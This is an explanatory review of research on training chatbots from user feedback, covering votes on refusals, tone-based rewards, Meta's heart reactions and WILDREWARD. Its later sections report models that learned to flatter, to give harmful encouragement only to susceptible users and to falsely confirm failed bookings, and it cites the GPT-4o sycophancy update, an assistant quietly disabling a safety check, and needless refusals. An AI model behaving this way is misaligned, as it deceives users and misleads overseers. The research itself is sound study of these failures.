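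None of these studies labels real complaints as frustration or moral objection, so the share of negative feedback that is moral is unknown for both clicks and messages. Relabeling the existing data would give only a partial answer. Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total, before sharing its data with the Stanford researchers. In those conversations, and in the unsettling chats that Don-Yehiya and colleagues set aside, a system is more likely than usual to have done something people would object to.

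## How voters and reward models judge refusals

Refusals are a useful test of what feedback records, because a refusal can be morally right and still frustrate the user. If a chatbot declines to write the restaurant owner's fake review, he doesn't get what he wanted, but most bystanders would say the chatbot did the right thing. A rating of the refusal should therefore be low if it mainly reflects frustration and high if it mainly reflects moral judgment. Ratings of a bad email are harder to interpret, because frustration and moral objection both lower them.

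A low rating for a refusal is still ambiguous, because the user may also think the refusal was wrong, as the woman who asked about wine and her antidepressant might.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for one or declares a tie. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the site doesn't pay its users, and anyone can vote without registering.

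Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied how refusals fare in these votes. Pasch kept only the 49,938 of the dataset's 57,477 comparisons that had a single prompt, so no voter had argued with a model before voting. Phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" appeared in about 6,700 of these comparisons, and Pasch labeled both responses by hand in 1,750 of those.

The 3,500 labels separate ethical refusals, which rest on concerns about law, safety or propriety, from technical refusals, which rest on a lack of ability or information. Responses that raise either kind of concern but still attempt the task count as disclaimers, and all other responses count as normal. A response that gives both ethical and technical reasons counts as ethical. Pasch was the only person who labeled the responses, but GPT-4 Turbo also labeled them, and its labels agreed fairly well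 with Pasch's (a kappa of 0.67). Pasch used the hand labels to train a classifier, which got 88% of held-out cases right, and ran it on all of the roughly 100,000 responses.

| Response | Share of responses | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
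| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |

Models that refuse a lot may also be worse in other ways, so Pasch ran a regression that adjusted for which two models were competing, the length of each response and how closely it matched the prompt. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points compared with a normal answer, and a technical refusal lowered it by 21.

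Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a 9-point higher win rate, and the same increase in similarity to the prompt with a 1.6-point higher rate. For technical refusals, the figure for similarity was 2.5 points, and length had no clear association with win rate. Voters seem to dislike stock phrases, though longer refusals may do better because they contain some useful information.

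Pasch also expected voters to be more forgiving of refusals when the request was plainly bad, and checked this with OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags prompts about violence, crime, hate and similar topics. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time and lost 43% on flagged prompts, compared with 7% and 55% on unflagged ones. But this comparison doesn't adjust for what the other model did. A flagged prompt is more likely to make both models refuse, which would produce fewer losses and more ties even if voters were no more forgiving. The tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. The rest often involved mild jokes, cheating in video games and the like, where many people would call the refusal a mistake.

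Pasch's paper appeared in January 2025, so all the models in it date from 2024 or earlier.

### Blocked, judged, or a different crowd

Annoyance at a blocked task can explain why both kinds of refusal lose, but not why ethical refusals lose more often, since the user gets no answer in either case. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can seem patronizing because it implies a judgment of the user, which would make the extra losses a kind of moral objection. But Pasch points out that votes don't show why people prefer one response to another.

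Ethical disclaimers did slightly better than technical ones against normal answers. The regression penalty was about 7 points for ethical disclaimers and 10 for technical ones, a difference well within the margin of error. This is a reason to doubt that voters punish moral comment as such, since ethical disclaimers should then have done worse. Voters seem to tolerate a moral remark when it accompanies an answer, but they might still resent one without an answer, or one aimed at them rather than at the topic.

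Many of the ethical refusals probably contained no moral remark. Pasch's example of the category is just an apology and a statement that the model can't help. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the reasons they gave for refusing. They found that 70% of refusals appealed to ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% cited inability. But three of the older models mostly gave no reason: GPT-4o in 92% of its refusals, and two versions of Llama 3.1 in 77% and 68%. Claude Opus 3, from early 2024, already moralized a good deal, so the Arena refusals probably included some with moral remarks and some without.

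Refusals have since become less apologetic. In Li and colleagues' comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models, those released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, while those released in early 2026 apologized in 0–4%. If people do mind being judged, the Arena votes may understate how they would react to a current model. Li and colleagues didn't test users' reactions.

Technical refusals may also do better because they are sometimes the best answer available. If someone asks for today's gold price, and one model says it can't look it up while the other invents a figure, a sensible voter picks the refusal. Ethical refusals would then lose more often than technical ones even if no voter felt judged.

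The last possibility is that different people ask the questions that lead to each kind of refusal, which could explain some of the gap between the two kinds. Someone who asks for the gold price has different aims from someone who wants to see whether a model will write something obscene, so confounding is a problem here too. Differences between users can't explain why a refusal loses to the answer beside it, because both responses in an Arena comparison go to the same person.

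Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found a way to reduce this problem in chat logs. Chatbot output is partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation to estimate how a refusal affects the chance that the user sends another message, adjusting for the prompt's content and a score for how risky it looked. The data came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and 13 combinations of model and prompt pool had enough cases for a precise estimate.

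In seven of the 13 models, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. For Koala-13b, the gap was 21 points before adjustment and 3 after, so most of the apparent reaction to refusals was due to the kinds of prompts the model refused. The adjustment changed the result much less for early versions of GPT-4, and refusals by the March 2023 version had the largest effect, at 17 points. The effect also varied with the user population. A refusal by the same version of GPT-4o lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 points in ordinary traffic and by 2.9 in a sample with more risky prompts, perhaps because people who send risky prompts expect refusals.

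Kireyev also had a language model sort the 3,046 messages that users sent after a refusal. In 58% of the non-empty messages, users retried or rephrased the request, and in another 20% they tried jailbreaks or other pressure, compared with 6.5% after an answer. Complaints without a retry were eight times as common after a refusal as after an answer, but made up at most 22% of the messages. Someone who retries still wants the task done, so most of these messages look like task frustration, though users who were offended may have left without writing.

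The best-supported explanation for most of the penalty is that refusals blocked the user's task. Ethical refusals drew an extra penalty, much of which could be because users differed and technical refusals sometimes have merit. Some voters probably did feel judged, but the votes don't show how many.

### Rating frustration and ethics separately

Researchers can ask people about the two reactions directly in an experiment. For *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people in the US each rate eight exchanges with chatbots, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Each exchange paired a neutral question with a purpose that the participant had to imagine. One question was how organizations usually prevent network intrusions. The harmless purpose was to protect an employer's network, and the harmful one was to break into other companies' networks.

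GPT-4o wrote five responses to each question:

- a full answer;
- a partial answer, which gives general information and leaves out usable details without saying so;
- a redirection, which declines and offers something related;
- a refusal with an explanation;
- a direct refusal with no reason.

Half of the participants got full answers when their purpose was harmless and one of the other four responses when it was harmful. The other half got the reverse. They rated how frustrated they were and how ethically appropriate the response was, among other things, on scales from 1 to 7. Adding up the published regression coefficients gives these approximate averages:

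| Response | Frustration, harmless purpose | Frustration, harmful purpose | Ethical appropriateness, harmless purpose | Ethical appropriateness, harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.1 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial answer | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Redirection | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Explained refusal | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Direct refusal | 5.4 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

Ratings of frustration and appropriateness mostly moved together. Explained refusals and redirections were about equally frustrating, but people who imagined a harmful purpose found the explained refusal more appropriate. Direct refusals were also rated a full point more appropriate when the purpose was harmful, so people took the ethics of their imagined request into account.

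Even so, they judged a full answer to someone with a harmful purpose more appropriate than any refusal. This is less alarming than it looks, because the chatbot couldn't know the purpose, the questions were innocent on their face, and the researchers had checked that no answer contained harmful content. Someone planning a break-in got the same general information as a network manager. The experiment therefore mainly tested needless refusals, and people might have rated a justified refusal quite differently. The participants were also playing a role, and the researchers couldn't check how well they kept to it.

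In the table, frustration after refusals was equal or slightly higher when the purpose was harmless than when it was harmful. This doesn't support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that people with harmful purposes react more negatively to refusals. They based that conclusion on individual coefficients from a regression that included the purpose, the chatbot's response, and whether the chatbot had treated the purpose correctly. In this design, the first two determine the third, so the individual coefficients have no unique values, although their sums do.

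Participants also rated how disturbed they were, meaning how personally bothered, hurt or distressed they felt by the way the chatbot handled the request. Disturbance is closer than frustration to an objection to being judged. Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal, which gave no reason, raised frustration by about 2.9 points and disturbance by 1.6, while an explained refusal raised them by 2.3 and 1.2. If people had heard the explanation as an accusation, the explained refusal should have disturbed them more than the direct one, but it disturbed them less. This fits Pasch's finding that longer ethical refusals win more often.

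Zheng and colleagues recommend partial answers because these had less than half the negative effect of direct refusals on most ratings. But the partial answers in this study were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was missing. Participants rated them about as transparent as refusals that openly explained themselves, presumably because they hadn't noticed the omission. Some users who found out later would object to the deception, and their original ratings would not include that objection.

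### Reward models on the same styles

Zheng and colleagues then gave the same five kinds of response to five widely used reward models and to GPT-4o, which rated them from −3 to 3. They used their own 45 neutral questions and 440 questions from CASE-Bench, a set of requests that sound harmful but can be harmless in context. They presented each question once with no stated purpose, once with a harmless purpose and once with a harmful one.

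The purpose strongly affected the scores. On the neutral questions, most reward models ranked full and partial answers first when the purpose was harmless, and direct or explained refusals first when it was harmful. On CASE-Bench, two models ranked the full answer first whatever the purpose, while others ranked it lower. A developer's choice of reward model could therefore determine whether a chatbot learns to answer such questions or refuse them.

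The reward models' rankings differed most clearly from the participants' on partial answers. Several reward models ranked direct refusals highest when the purpose was harmful, and often ranked partial answers last among the four alternatives to a full answer. Zheng and colleagues think this helps explain why the nine chatbots they tested seldom gave partial answers. They treat the mismatch as a flaw in the reward models, which is fair if a reward model should predict user satisfaction. But a reward model that ranks a direct refusal highest for a would-be burglar may be tracking acceptability, and users' frustration is a poor standard for correcting it.

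### Finding the preferences in seven datasets

Pasch and Zheng decided in advance to look at refusals. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds out what distinguishes winning responses without being told what to look for. They applied it to seven preference datasets, after removing questions with a correct answer, such as math problems. It works as follows:

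1. Turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the two responses differ.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that has to reconstruct each difference from a few of its 32 features, about four on average, so each feature tends to capture one recurring contrast.
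3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask it to describe the contrast in words. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the labels don't match its values.
4. Estimate how each remaining feature affects the vote.

The last step uses a logistic regression:

P(first response wins) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the votes. A negative β means that the feature goes with losing, whatever the length. The researchers convert this into a change in win rate. Some of their results concern refusals:

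| Dataset | Feature of the response | Share of pairs with the feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 points |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate description | 9% | −14 points |
| Arena | Claims it can generate images instead of saying it can't | 9% | −3 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | 9% | −14 points |
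| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | 20% | −14 points |

Refusing was the feature Arena voters disliked most. Movva and colleagues read the response pairs in which this feature was strongest. They found that models were correctly refusing toxic requests while the other model often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. These votes cover newer models than Pasch's, such as Llama 4 Maverick from 2025, so the penalty for refusing isn't limited to older models.

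In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, by contrast, refusing a violent or illegal request made a response more likely to win. Different instructions may explain much of this difference, since Anthropic asked workers to pick out the more harmful reply, while Arena visitors vote by whatever criteria they like. A developer who merges the two datasets, which Movva and colleagues say is common practice, trains one reward model on conflicting preferences about refusals.

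When Movva and colleagues removed every pair in which either model had explicitly refused, voters still preferred the more sexual response by about as much. So at least some voters wanted the sexual content and weren't only reacting to refusals. The small penalty for falsely claiming to generate images fits the idea that an honest technical refusal sometimes deserves to win.

The features contain information about why people chose as they did. In one dataset, some annotators had written down their reasons, which the method never used. A language model judged that 60% of those reasons matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The method finds correlations, though, and a short description never captures a feature completely.

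### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to correct the Arena data. They took up to 1,000 comparisons in which the feature was strongest, swapped the winner and loser in each, and trained a reward model on the corrected data. They then tested the model on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where random guessing gets 25% of the safety questions right.

The reward model trained on the original votes got 8.9% right, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. Reversing 1,000 votes, a small part of the data, raised this to 46.2% without significantly changing the model's scores on other abilities such as math and instruction-following.

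The correction replaces the voters' judgment with the researchers' wherever a refusal stands out, so it doesn't separate frustration from moral judgment in the votes. It works because most of those refusals were justified. If used more widely, it would also reverse votes against needless refusals, including a vote by the woman who asked about wine. The tests Movva and colleagues report don't show whether the corrected model had started refusing too often. Even after the correction, the model got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

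Such votes also affect the public rankings of chatbots. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's ratings with the reversed votes, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Why the chat logs look different

These results seem to conflict with the finding from chat logs that refusals were about as common before complaints as before praise. Pasch's figures, put in the same form, show that refusals of both kinds made up about 8% of losing responses on Arena and 2% of winning ones.

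The side-by-side format probably explains part of the difference. An Arena voter who gets a refusal usually sees an answer next to it, which shows that a model could have helped, and can vote with one click. A chatbot user sees only the refusal and has to write something to complain.

Many users write nothing after a refusal. Kireyev's 13 main samples come from the same two collections as the log study. In these samples, the models refused about 22,000 opening prompts, and only about one user in seven sent another message. Many chats end after one exchange anyway, but in several samples the refusals made that more likely. The log study doesn't cover the users who left.

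Retries should have had the opposite effect from departures. Most users who wrote back after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, which the log study counts as negative feedback, so refusals should have been overrepresented among the responses that drew it. The two effects may partly cancel out, and errors by the log study's classifier would hide some of any remaining difference. Kireyev's samples also include only prompts with some sign of risk, so they may not represent refusals in general.

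How a reward model scores refusals therefore depends heavily on which data the developer chooses. Arena votes would train it to rank refusals among the worst responses, while follow-up messages would train it to score them much like other responses. Researchers could test the explanations by taking prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and counting how many users complained, retried or left in each case.

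## Training on users' reactions and tone

Few users vote on answers, but most react in some way. Developers can therefore collect much more feedback by turning reactions, such as an irritated reply, a heart or a frown, into scores. A score computed from the emotional tone of a user's words, voice or face is called a sentiment reward. Unlike a thumbs-down, tone varies in strength, but developers can't tell from the strength of a reaction what caused it.

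### Working out what a teacher values

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021) used a simple game to test whether software can learn from what people say to it. A learner steers a robot for eight seconds and collects colored shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. A teacher, who can see the points, then comments by chat, and the pair repeats this for ten rounds. After 104 pairs of people had played, the researchers replaced the learner with software.

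The software treats each message as evidence of what the teacher values. It extracts a sentiment score, s, and a list, f, of the features of the task that the message is about. It then assumes that

s = f · w + noise,

where w holds the value the teacher places on each feature, and f · w adds up the values of the features in the message. A regression finds the values that best explain the teacher's tone so far.

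The features a message refers to, f, depend on the type of message. For an evaluation such as "Good job", f contains the features of whatever the learner just did. For a suggested action such as "Top left would have been better", f contains the features of the shapes in that corner. For a description such as "I think Yellow is bad", f contains only yellow. When people taught other people, 63% of rounds included an evaluation, 34% a description and 6% a suggested action.

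The researchers built three learners:

- The literal learner uses only the sentiment that the teacher expresses.
- The pragmatic learner also assumes that a teacher who mentions "pink circles" in a neutral tone probably likes them, and that features the teacher doesn't mention matter less.
- The inference network is a small neural network that learned from the recorded games to predict a teacher's values directly from the words and the learner's actions.

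Another 148 people then taught one of the three.

| Learner | Average share of the best possible score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7% |
| Inference network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

The pragmatic learner came close to the human result, even though only the human learners received their score after each round. So tone can be quite informative once the software can identify what it refers to. But nothing in this game could be morally wrong. The teachers wanted points, so their negative comments were about performance, apart from some frustration with partners who ignored them.

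### "That was awful"

Suppose a household robot learns in the same way. On Monday it drops a plate while clearing the dinner table, and its owner says, "That was awful." On Tuesday it reads the daughter's diary while tidying her bedroom, and the owner says the same thing. If the sentiment score is −14 both times, a robot with the literal learner's settings assigns a value of about −13.5 to each of four features: clearing the table, dropping a plate, tidying the bedroom and reading the diary.

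Later feedback can partly resolve this. If the owner praises the robot for clearing the table without breaking anything, the value of clearing rises and the value of dropping plates stays low. Praise for tidying the bedroom without prying has the same effect on the values of tidying and prying. This again requires overlap, meaning the software must see each chore both with and without the offense.

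Even then, the robot has only learned that dropping plates and reading diaries are about equally bad, although they call for different changes. It can stop reading diaries right away, but it needs a better grip to stop dropping plates. If its grip doesn't improve, the easiest way to avoid the penalty for dropping plates is to leave the table uncleared.

The software also adds values together, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any offense. Suppose the owner's delight when the robot finds lost keys has a value of 17. If the diary mentions where the keys are, reading it to find them has a net value of 3.5. An owner who merely found the diary incident irritating might accept that trade, but one who thought it was wrong probably wouldn't.

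The owner could prevent some of this by saying "carry fewer plates" or "never read her diary". Descriptions were also more useful in Sumers and colleagues' game, where the pragmatic learner scored 58.2% when trained only on descriptions and 50.4% when trained only on evaluations. A sentiment reward that keeps only a message's tone loses the instruction or description in it.

### Tone at work

Unlike the players in the game, who were there to teach, most users want an answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. A language model rated the tone of every user message after the first in each conversation, on the assumption that the tone reflected the assistant's previous answer.

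About 7% of the developers' roughly 36,000 messages had a negative tone and 1% had a positive one. The developers used the thumbs buttons for only 0.6% of answers, so tone produced more than ten times as many signals. The model's tone ratings were reasonably accurate. Two researchers labeled 150 messages by hand, and their labels matched the model's for 75% of the messages and for 85% of those the model had rated negative.

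The model mostly detected satisfaction or frustration with the work. One strongly negative message read "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" Nam and colleagues also warn that developers may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong. Satisfaction can hide a moral problem in the same way. For example, a developer may well thank an assistant that made a failing safety check pass by quietly disabling it.

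At first, the model rated many pasted error messages as negative because they are full of words like "failed". Nam and colleagues added a step that separated the error log from the developer's own words and rated only the developer's words. Moral subjects could cause a similar problem that is harder to fix. Someone who describes an abusive boss uses negative words of their own but may be happy with the assistant's advice. A sentiment reward could then penalize the assistant for the subject of the conversation.

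Nam and colleagues propose using tone mainly to find conversations worth studying, and to select training examples. The first use is safer because a person who reads the conversation can often work out what the complaint was about, while nobody checks this if a tone score goes straight into training.

### Voice and face

A disgusted face looks different from a bored one, so video might seem likely to help. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) describes a way to learn from recorded video calls between people. After each call, which lasted about half an hour on average, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. The method has three steps:

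1. A language model reads the transcript, one listener's rating, and a description of that listener's reactions. These include pitch, loudness, gaze, nods and smiles, as well as scores for facial expressions such as anger, contempt and disgust. The model divides the rating among the speaker's remarks so that the parts add up to the whole.
2. A smaller reward model learns to predict these parts from the text alone.
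3. Reinforcement learning trains a chatbot to produce remarks that the reward model scores highly.

In one call, the speaker asks whether the listener has finished college. A version of the method that used only the transcript scored the question as neutral or slightly positive, while the version with voice and face scored it as clearly negative. The paper suggests that the listener's reactions may have signaled discomfort, which would be missing from the transcript.

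But the listener might have found the question tedious or rude. The method estimates only how much each remark contributed to pleasant or unpleasant feelings, so boredom and contempt lower the same score. Keeping the facial scores separate might not solve this, since contempt and disgust didn't track severe, intended harm in the 2021 study of moral outrage.

Little of the facial information reached the final reward model. It scored remarks that drew a positive expression only 0.012 higher than other remarks, compared with 0.256 for a reward model trained directly on facial expressions. The chatbot still improved in some ways. When raters chose the most interesting response from several systems, they picked this chatbot's 21.7% of the time and the original model's 8.7%. The method can evidently make a chatbot's responses more interesting without identifying why a listener was displeased.

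### What people insult chatbots for

Insults are the most extreme form of negative tone, and there is now some evidence about what provokes them. *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (24 Канал, 2026) says that Searchable, the company whose report Cawley covered, analyzed 8 million messages to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from September 2025 to September 2026. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) attributes 52% of abusive messages to chatbots ignoring instructions, giving wrong or invented answers, or misunderstanding requests, and another 8% to safety refusals and lecturing.

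Most of the abuse with a known cause therefore looks like task frustration, but both groups mix motives. The first group would include a lawyer who swears at a chatbot for inventing a court case, whether the anger is about the wasted afternoon or about being lied to. The second includes both people who were blocked and people who felt judged.

Refusals also seem to provoke a disproportionate share of abuse, since they made up much less than 8% of responses in the older chat logs. This comparison is rough because the 8% includes lectures and comes from newer chatbots. Still, it fits the votes on Chatbot Arena better than it fits the findings from the older logs. Penalizing every answer that provoked an insult would probably mainly reward competence, but it would also discourage refusals, including justified ones.

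Chatbots resolved the user's problem in 24% of cases with insults and 35% of cases without. This gap, which 24 Канал presents as proof that rudeness makes answers worse, could exist even if insults had no effect, because people are more likely to swear when a problem is already going badly.

Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited sustained and needless abuse of Claude since November 12, 2026, according to 葉. If users become more polite as a result, a system that detects complaints by looking for rude words will miss more of them, whether they express task frustration or moral objection.

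### Training on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta trained a model on the heart, or "Love" reaction, that users of its Meta AI chatbot can leave on an answer. The heart is always friendly, and users leave it on about 0.1% of messages. The researchers preferred hearts partly because they were linked to users coming back. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

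The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Every answer without one counted as a zero, whether it failed, appalled the user, or was a good answer that the user read without reacting. A missing heart therefore gives even less information about complaints than a thumbs-down does, since it doesn't show whether the user had a complaint at all.

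The reward model predicted hearts very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts.

Meta then used it, along with one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety, both based on expert annotators' judgments, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The researchers kept the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, varied the weight on hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

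| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain was small in absolute terms, raising the share of messages that received a heart from 0.1% to about 0.13%. The extra hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot wrote in a more cheerful tone and used more exclamation marks.

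The chatbot also said goodbye too readily. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Users had liked the friendly end of a good conversation, but the chatbot learned to say goodbye even when there had been no such conversation. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, for instance to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

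The reward model for hearts sometimes penalized valid refusals, because users rarely like being refused. The researchers tried to filter out these cases with a small safety classifier, but this helped only slightly, so they kept the data and relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias. This worked only partly, and both versions trained on hearts still scored somewhat lower on safety than the version trained without them.

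The reward model for hearts was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it might give a high score to a warm, moving email about an invented child. The safety reward might penalize the email, but it was trained on prompts with harmful intent, and the charity worker didn't intend any harm.

### A reward model built from replies

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' follow-up messages, including complaints. They had a language model sort each follow-up message in WildChat into one of five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. In a sample of 10,000, about 82% of messages expressed no view of the answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. To find more positive examples, the researchers counted relevant follow-up questions as engagement and relabeled some neutral messages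 that were close in time and topic to a positive one. They then dropped the remaining neutral messages, leaving about 186,000 examples.

The four remaining levels become scores from 1 to 4. For each answer, the reward model estimates the probability that the user's reaction will be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3, and adds these to 1 to get the score. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The scale is finer than a thumbs rating, but it measures how satisfied the user was, so moral objections and complaints about errors would both get a 1 or a 2.

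Peng and colleagues read some of the messages and noticed that users sometimes complained about correct refusals. They had a language model check the negative feedback for such cases, and it corrected about 572, or 0.3% of the data. To see whether this mattered, they retrained the smaller of their two reward models without the correction, and also without the step that recovered extra positive examples. The table shows how often each version preferred the right response in two sets of safety tests.

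| Training data | Sensitive request, refusal is right | Harmless request, helpful answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the extra positive examples | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without the refusal correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

A few hundred frustrated users were apparently enough to make the reward model penalize refusals. Movva and colleagues found something similar when they reversed 1,000 Arena votes. The size of the effect is less certain. Removing the extra positive examples also lowered the first score by 22 points, although that step had nothing to do with refusals, and removing both steps did less damage than removing the correction alone. Small changes to the data seem to move this model's boundary between answering and refusing a long way.

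The correction also made the reward model wrongly score a refusal higher than a helpful answer for 28% of harmless requests, compared with 3% without the correction. The uncorrected model might have been better for the woman who asked about wine and her antidepressant.

This is the clearest training evidence that developers can misread task frustration as a fault in the answer. However, the correction only covers users who were unhappy with a response that was right, not those who were happy with one that was wrong, such as the restaurant owner with his fake review.

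For ordinary performance, *WILDREWARD* makes user feedback look more usable than *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* did. Peng and colleagues score only the answer that drew the reaction, so they don't have to assume that answers improve after a complaint. On the hardest part of a benchmark that tests whether style misleads reward models, their larger model scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On another standard benchmark, it scored 86.0%, and the best of the eight scored 95.1%.

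They also used it to train Llama 3.1 8B, whose average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Training with a conventional reward model raised the average to 60.4. The benchmarks cover mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and writing, so the gains reflect how well the model did its tasks and don't show whether it behaved more acceptably.

### When the user is pleased

Filtering out mistaken complaints doesn't help when users don't complain. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to play users and rate their conversations with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained the model with KTO on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new model.

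In one setting, users described a temptation such as drugs or violence and gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged it. The original model had safety training and almost never encouraged users in this way, but it learned to within a few rounds of training. It told a chef recovering from a heroin overdose that a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea. In another setting, users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree with them however extreme their views were.

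Unsurprisingly, a model learns to encourage people who reward encouragement. In the more important experiment, only 2% of the users were susceptible, while the other 98% preferred sensible advice. The model could use a short note about each user's history and character to tell the groups apart. It learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and behaved normally with everyone else. When a chef, Mateo, admitted to shouting at his staff and his wife, the model helped the "independent" version of him look for the causes of his anger, but told the "gullible" version that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

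This makes it less likely that a few conscientious users will supply the missing objections. Here nearly all the users would have rated the harmful advice poorly, but their ratings protected only themselves. Pooling their ratings with those of the susceptible users could have helped if the model had been unable to tell the two groups apart, but personalization, which many users want, lets it do so.

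The simulation does not show how common such users are, because Williams and colleagues instructed some of the simulated users to reward harmful advice. They argue only that a small minority of real users plausibly behave this way. The model was also small and is now old, though they expect stronger training methods to make the problem worse.

The researchers tried to replace the missing objections in two ways. First, they mixed in safety data, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, for up to three quarters of the training examples. This did little to reduce the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in some settings the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the filter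 let through.

### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case with real users. OpenAI had combined several changes, including greater use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI judged that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It said user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, and the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift toward flattery. It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

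OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed, so they are best seen as one cause among several. The episode does confirm that a model can get good ratings while behaving in ways many people find objectionable. The model also did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. The expert testers' unease was closer to a moral objection than anything in the ratings.

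Flattery also remains a problem, and it can harm people other than the user. *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* (O'Brien, 2026) reported on a study in *Science* that found chatbots flatter and validate users so readily that their advice can damage relationships and reinforce harmful behavior. As with the fake restaurant review, a user who is told they were right in a quarrel will probably be pleased, but the other person doesn't get to rate the answer.

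In these cases the moral objection is missing from the data, so it can't be mistaken for frustration in training. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of the reasons for thumbs-down ratings, and the simulated users who disliked harmful advice gave ratings without reasons. If some of them thought the advice was morally wrong and others thought it was useless, training treated their ratings alike, but the experiment had no condition to test whether this made a difference.

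### Bad ratings for an honest answer

One setting in Williams and colleagues' experiment involves misread negative feedback. Users asked the model to book a table or a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that only the model could see. When the model told them about the error, users tended to give low ratings because they were frustrated at having no booking. The failure wasn't the model's fault, but the low ratings counted against its honest message.

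The model learned three ways to avoid telling users that a restaurant booking had failed. It said the booking had succeeded, carried on as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of going. A real user would presumably object to the false confirmation on arriving at the restaurant, but the rating came before that. The ratings therefore reflected users' frustration but not the objection that would have followed, so training taught the model to lie.

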